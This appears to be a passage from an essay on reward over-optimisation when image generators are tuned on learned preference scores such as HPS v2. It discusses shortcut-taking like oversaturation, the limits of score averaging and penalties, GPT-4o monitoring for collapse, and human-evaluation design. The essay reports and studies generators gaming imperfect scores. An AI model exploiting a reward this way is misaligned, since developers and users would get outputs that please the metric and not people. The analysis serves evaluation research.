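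A comparison of two sizes of Janus-Pro suggests that tuning on the same score can help one generator and harm another. The language model GPT-4o rated the images from 0 to 1. Tuning the one-billion-parameter version on HPS v2 raised its realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. Tuning the stronger seven-billion-parameter version lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, although it raised aesthetics from 0.55 to 0.65. A weak generator can raise its score by fixing obvious faults, but once few remain, exaggerating colour may be the easiest way to raise it further. These ratings came from an AI system, so they need to be checked against people's.

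### Why combining scores helps only in part

One remedy is to tune the generator on several scores at once, so that it cannot succeed by exploiting an error in just one. This works to the extent that the scores make different mistakes.

Suppose nine reward models have errors of the same size, and half of each model's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, while the other half is independent between models. Averaging their scores divides the independent half by nine and leaves the shared half unchanged. The error variance falls to about 56% of a single model's, and the typical error to about 75%. Adding more such models could never bring the typical error below about 71%.

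Training on a sum of scores can also improve mainly one of them. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS v2 with the object detector, most of the improvement during training was in HPS v2, and the pictures were still oversaturated. Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP's score to HPS v2 reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

Combining scores works better when one measures something that another doesn't. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tuned a generator on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The generator learned to draw the objects and leave out most of the background, which GenEval does not check. Adding HPS v2.1 brought back fuller scenes. But after long enough training, the generator could still come to rely on such shortcuts, so Liang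 and colleagues recommend stopping early even with several scores.

To catch defects that the other scores missed, Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as an extra score. An automatic procedure rewrote the question in response to the model's mistakes. The final version included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, so that a melting clock in a surrealist picture would not count as a fault. The image without defects scored higher in about 80% of the 202 pairs. If those pairs included images used to improve the question, that figure is too high.

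Adding the new score to HPS v2 raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66, above the original model's 0.55. Its aesthetics rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58 but stayed above the original model's. The method fixes a known fault, but longer tuning may introduce a new one, which a developer will have to notice before writing a score for it.

### Why a penalty only delays the problem

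Developers also rely on β, the penalty for drifting from the original generator, to prevent over-optimisation. But the penalty treats two images the same if they have the same score and the original generator was equally likely to make them, even if one scores highly for its well-drawn hands and the other for its garish colour. The penalty does discourage images that the original generator would almost never have made, which gives some protection against rare defects. These defects still become common if the score rewards them strongly enough.

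This fits what Liang and colleagues observed. The penalty slowed the rise in the score, but when they compared images by eye, penalised and unpenalised generators with about the same score had much the same faults. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found something similar in language models, where the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. Liu and colleagues likewise report that penalties and limits on the size of each update delayed the unrequested people and the drift towards illustration.

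A delay is still useful because it gives the developer more time to stop, but she needs evidence about the images besides the score to know when. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used GPT-4o to check sample images at regular intervals during training. If it detected early signs of collapse, the system dropped the reward model responsible and restored an earlier saved version of the generator. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

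Ba and colleagues also argue that the highest score a generator can reach with a good picture differs between prompts, so pushing every image towards one common target encourages shortcuts where that target is out of reach. But the objective they criticise simply subtracts each score from a constant target. Changing that constant does not alter the direction of training, so the target cannot be the cause of the shortcuts. A more plausible cause is that the objective keeps pushing the generator to raise the score, however high it already is.

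Their own method limits the scores that training aims for on each prompt. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and several reward models score them. The method keeps the images that no other image matches or beats on every score, and training moves the scores of weaker images towards theirs. The targets are therefore scores the original generator has already reached. A later stage allows higher targets, but only with the reward models that have not shown signs of collapse.

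### When a score falls and the images improve

Better images can also get lower scores. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) found that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give unduly low scores to images with rich detail and high aesthetic quality. A developer who relied on these scores might reject a change that people would like.

A possible reason is that preference training starts from CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its caption. A plain picture of a lighthouse very closely matches the caption "a lighthouse on a cliff". A better picture might add wet rock, a keeper's garden and a distant ship, but the caption doesn't mention these details, so the match can get weaker.

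The age of HPS v2's training data is another likely reason. The raters mostly compared images from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 2. When a developer uses HPS v2 to score a 2026 generator, nearly every image is outside the range those raters saw, even before any tuning. The extremal form of Goodhart's law then applies to ordinary use as well as to optimisation.

Ba and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ICCV paper, measured how well four scores predict people's choices on Pick-a-Pic and on a newer set of high-quality images. CLIP predicted 60% of choices correctly and HPS 73%. The ICCV paper's two scores, ICT for content and HP for general appeal, each reached 88%. The team built the newer set as well as ICT and HP, so part of these two scores' lead may come from training on similar material. An independent test on images from current generators would show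 how far the older scores have fallen behind.

### Tuned generators that people preferred

People have also preferred tuned generators in direct comparisons. Ba and colleagues used their method to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. Ten annotators compared the tuned generator's images with those of other versions, in random order, for prompts from real users. They considered both fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal, and preferred the tuned generator to the original 76.3% of the time.

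The study used 300 prompts, but every win rate it reports matches a whole number out of 93 (76.34%, for example, is 71 out of 93). Each comparison may therefore rest on as few as 93 verdicts. If so, the 95% confidence interval for that 76.34% is about 67% to 84%, which is still a clear preference for the tuned version.

The annotators never compared the versions with simpler kinds of tuning to the original, but they compared each of them, and the original, with Ba and colleagues' version. From those win rates, we can use the Bradley–Terry formula to roughly estimate how often people would have preferred each simpler version to the original. The second column of the table shows how often HPS scored each version's image above the original's, on a different set of prompts.

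| Version | HPS preferred it to the original | People preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues' method | 62% | 76% |
| Tuned on HP alone | 57% | 67% (estimated) |
| Tuned on HPS alone | 88% | 53% (estimated) |
| Tuned on a weighted sum of four scores | 86% | 45% (estimated) |

The two versions that did best by HPS did worst with people. The version tuned on HPS alone won 88% of comparisons by HPS score and perhaps 53% by human judgment. The human estimates are very uncertain, because each comparison had only 93 verdicts, and the true figure for this version could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%. They also depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption that everybody's preferences fit a single scale. But the contrast is large enough to justify a direct test, which would need only a few hundred more comparisons.

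The successful tuning was restrained. Ba and colleagues left the generator's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, using only the last two steps of image generation to calculate each correction. They used GPT-4o to monitor for collapse throughout. The average PickScore, which was not used in training, rose only from 22.74 to 22.82.

The other human tests also involved limited tuning. In those tests, the generators tuned by Ban and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues won roughly 53% to 60% of comparisons with the originals.

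The good and bad results are compatible. Both would occur if human judgment first rises with the score and later falls, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. The human tests would then cover the early part of the curve, and the reports of damage, which came from longer or less careful training, would cover the later part. But the studies used different generators, scores and methods, so their results can't be plotted on one curve. Plotting one would require raters to judge images from several stages of the same training run. Comparing the studies by number of training steps would not work, because 160 steps in one study may change a generator more than 780 in another.

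### Checking one reward model with another

Researchers often check a tuned generator with a reward model that they did not use in tuning. This takes little effort, and it works if the two reward models make unrelated mistakes. But models trained on the same images or the same people's judgments, or built on the same base model, are likely to share some mistakes.

Suppose each score is the sum of three parts, each with a variance of 1:

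training score = quality + shared error + its own error

check score = quality + shared error + a different error of its own

If selection raises the training score by 3, each of its parts rises by 1 on average. Quality rises by 1, but the check score rises by 2 because it also includes the shared error. The researchers would think the images had improved twice as much as they had. If the two scores shared no error, the check score would rise by 1, the same as quality.

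The results in *Pref-GRPO* show how little such a check can reveal. After tuning on HPS v2, FLUX.1-dev scored higher than the original on all four of the other scores tested, including PickScore and ImageReward, but did worse on all three tests of how well images follow their prompts. On the test that Wang and colleagues designed, it fell from 61.3 to 58.8, with the largest drop in following a requested style. These results may come from a point in training before the images collapsed, but a researcher who looked only at the other preference scores would still have missed the decline in prompt-following.

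Liu and colleagues used PickScore as what they call a "golden" measure. In one experiment, they tuned a generator on HPSv3 and checked it with PickScore. But HPSv3 was trained partly on data from Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied PickScore's training data and the experiment's prompts. If Pick-a-Pic's users tended to choose brighter images, both models could give such images higher scores.

A fall in the check score is more informative than a rise, because errors it shares with the training score tend to push both in the same direction and so make a fall less likely. When Liu and colleagues trained for much longer on their own reward model, the check score, PickScore, stalled or fell. Researchers who see a fall have good reason to look at the images.

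A general-purpose AI judge makes different mistakes from a preference score, but it needs to be tested on each question it is used to answer. Wang and colleagues had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether images met specific points in their prompts, and compared its answers with those of five people. It agreed with the majority 83% of the time overall and 79% of the time on points that required logical reasoning. This supports using the model to check whether images match their prompts, but provides little evidence about whether people would like the images.

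### What a sound test needs

A sound test would use raters whose judgments did not train any score involved in the tuning. They would compare images from the original generator with images from versions saved at several stages of tuning, without knowing which version made which image. Testing only one version could mislead researchers about what the score can do, since people might like the version at step 100 and dislike the one at step 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 780 independent comparisons. Repeated verdicts on the same pair of images are not fully independent, so they add less information than verdicts on different pairs.

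At least some raters should judge images for prompts they wrote themselves, since other people have to guess what the writer wanted. Among the human tests above, Arena's voters come closest to this. Researchers could also ask these raters which images they ended up using, which would be evidence about their purposes as well as their first choices.

Researchers should ask separately which image fits the prompt better and which is more appealing. A single question leaves it unclear whether tuning improved fit or appeal. If a tuned generator wins 65% of comparisons for appeal and 45% for fit, a single question might give 55%, which looks like a modest success and hides the loss on fit. It would help to ask different people each question, because someone who has just called an image beautiful may be more inclined to say that it fits.

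An average can also hide losses for some users. If 80% of raters prefer the tuned generator two thirds of the time and the other 20% prefer it only 30% of the time, the overall win rate is about 59%. Researchers should therefore report results by group, with raters grouped by taste as well as by age or nationality. They should also record changes in who appears in the pictures, since tuning can alter people's apparent age, gender, race and attractiveness even when the prompt doesn't specify these traits.

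The same raters should judge some of the pairs again after a few weeks, with the images' positions switched. They may prefer strong colour at first and tire of it later. If the tuned generator's win rate fell from 65% to 52% in the second session, the tuning would have improved first impressions more than lasting preference. The second session would also show how consistent the raters are, which limits how high any win rate can reasonably go.

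Finally, the test has to measure diversity, which ordinary pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a tuned generator shows every lighthouse against the same golden sunset. Raters who each compare one of its pictures with one from the original generator may prefer the sunset every time, but a user who asks for ten lighthouses would get the same sunset in all ten pictures. Liang and colleagues saw tuned generators repeat styles, colours and visual templates.

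Researchers could make several images per prompt with each generator and measure how similar they are with an image model that was not used in the tuning. They could also show people four images from each generator and ask which set they would rather choose from. If people prefer the tuned generator's single images but the other generator's sets, tuning to the score has made the typical image more attractive but left users with less variety to choose from.
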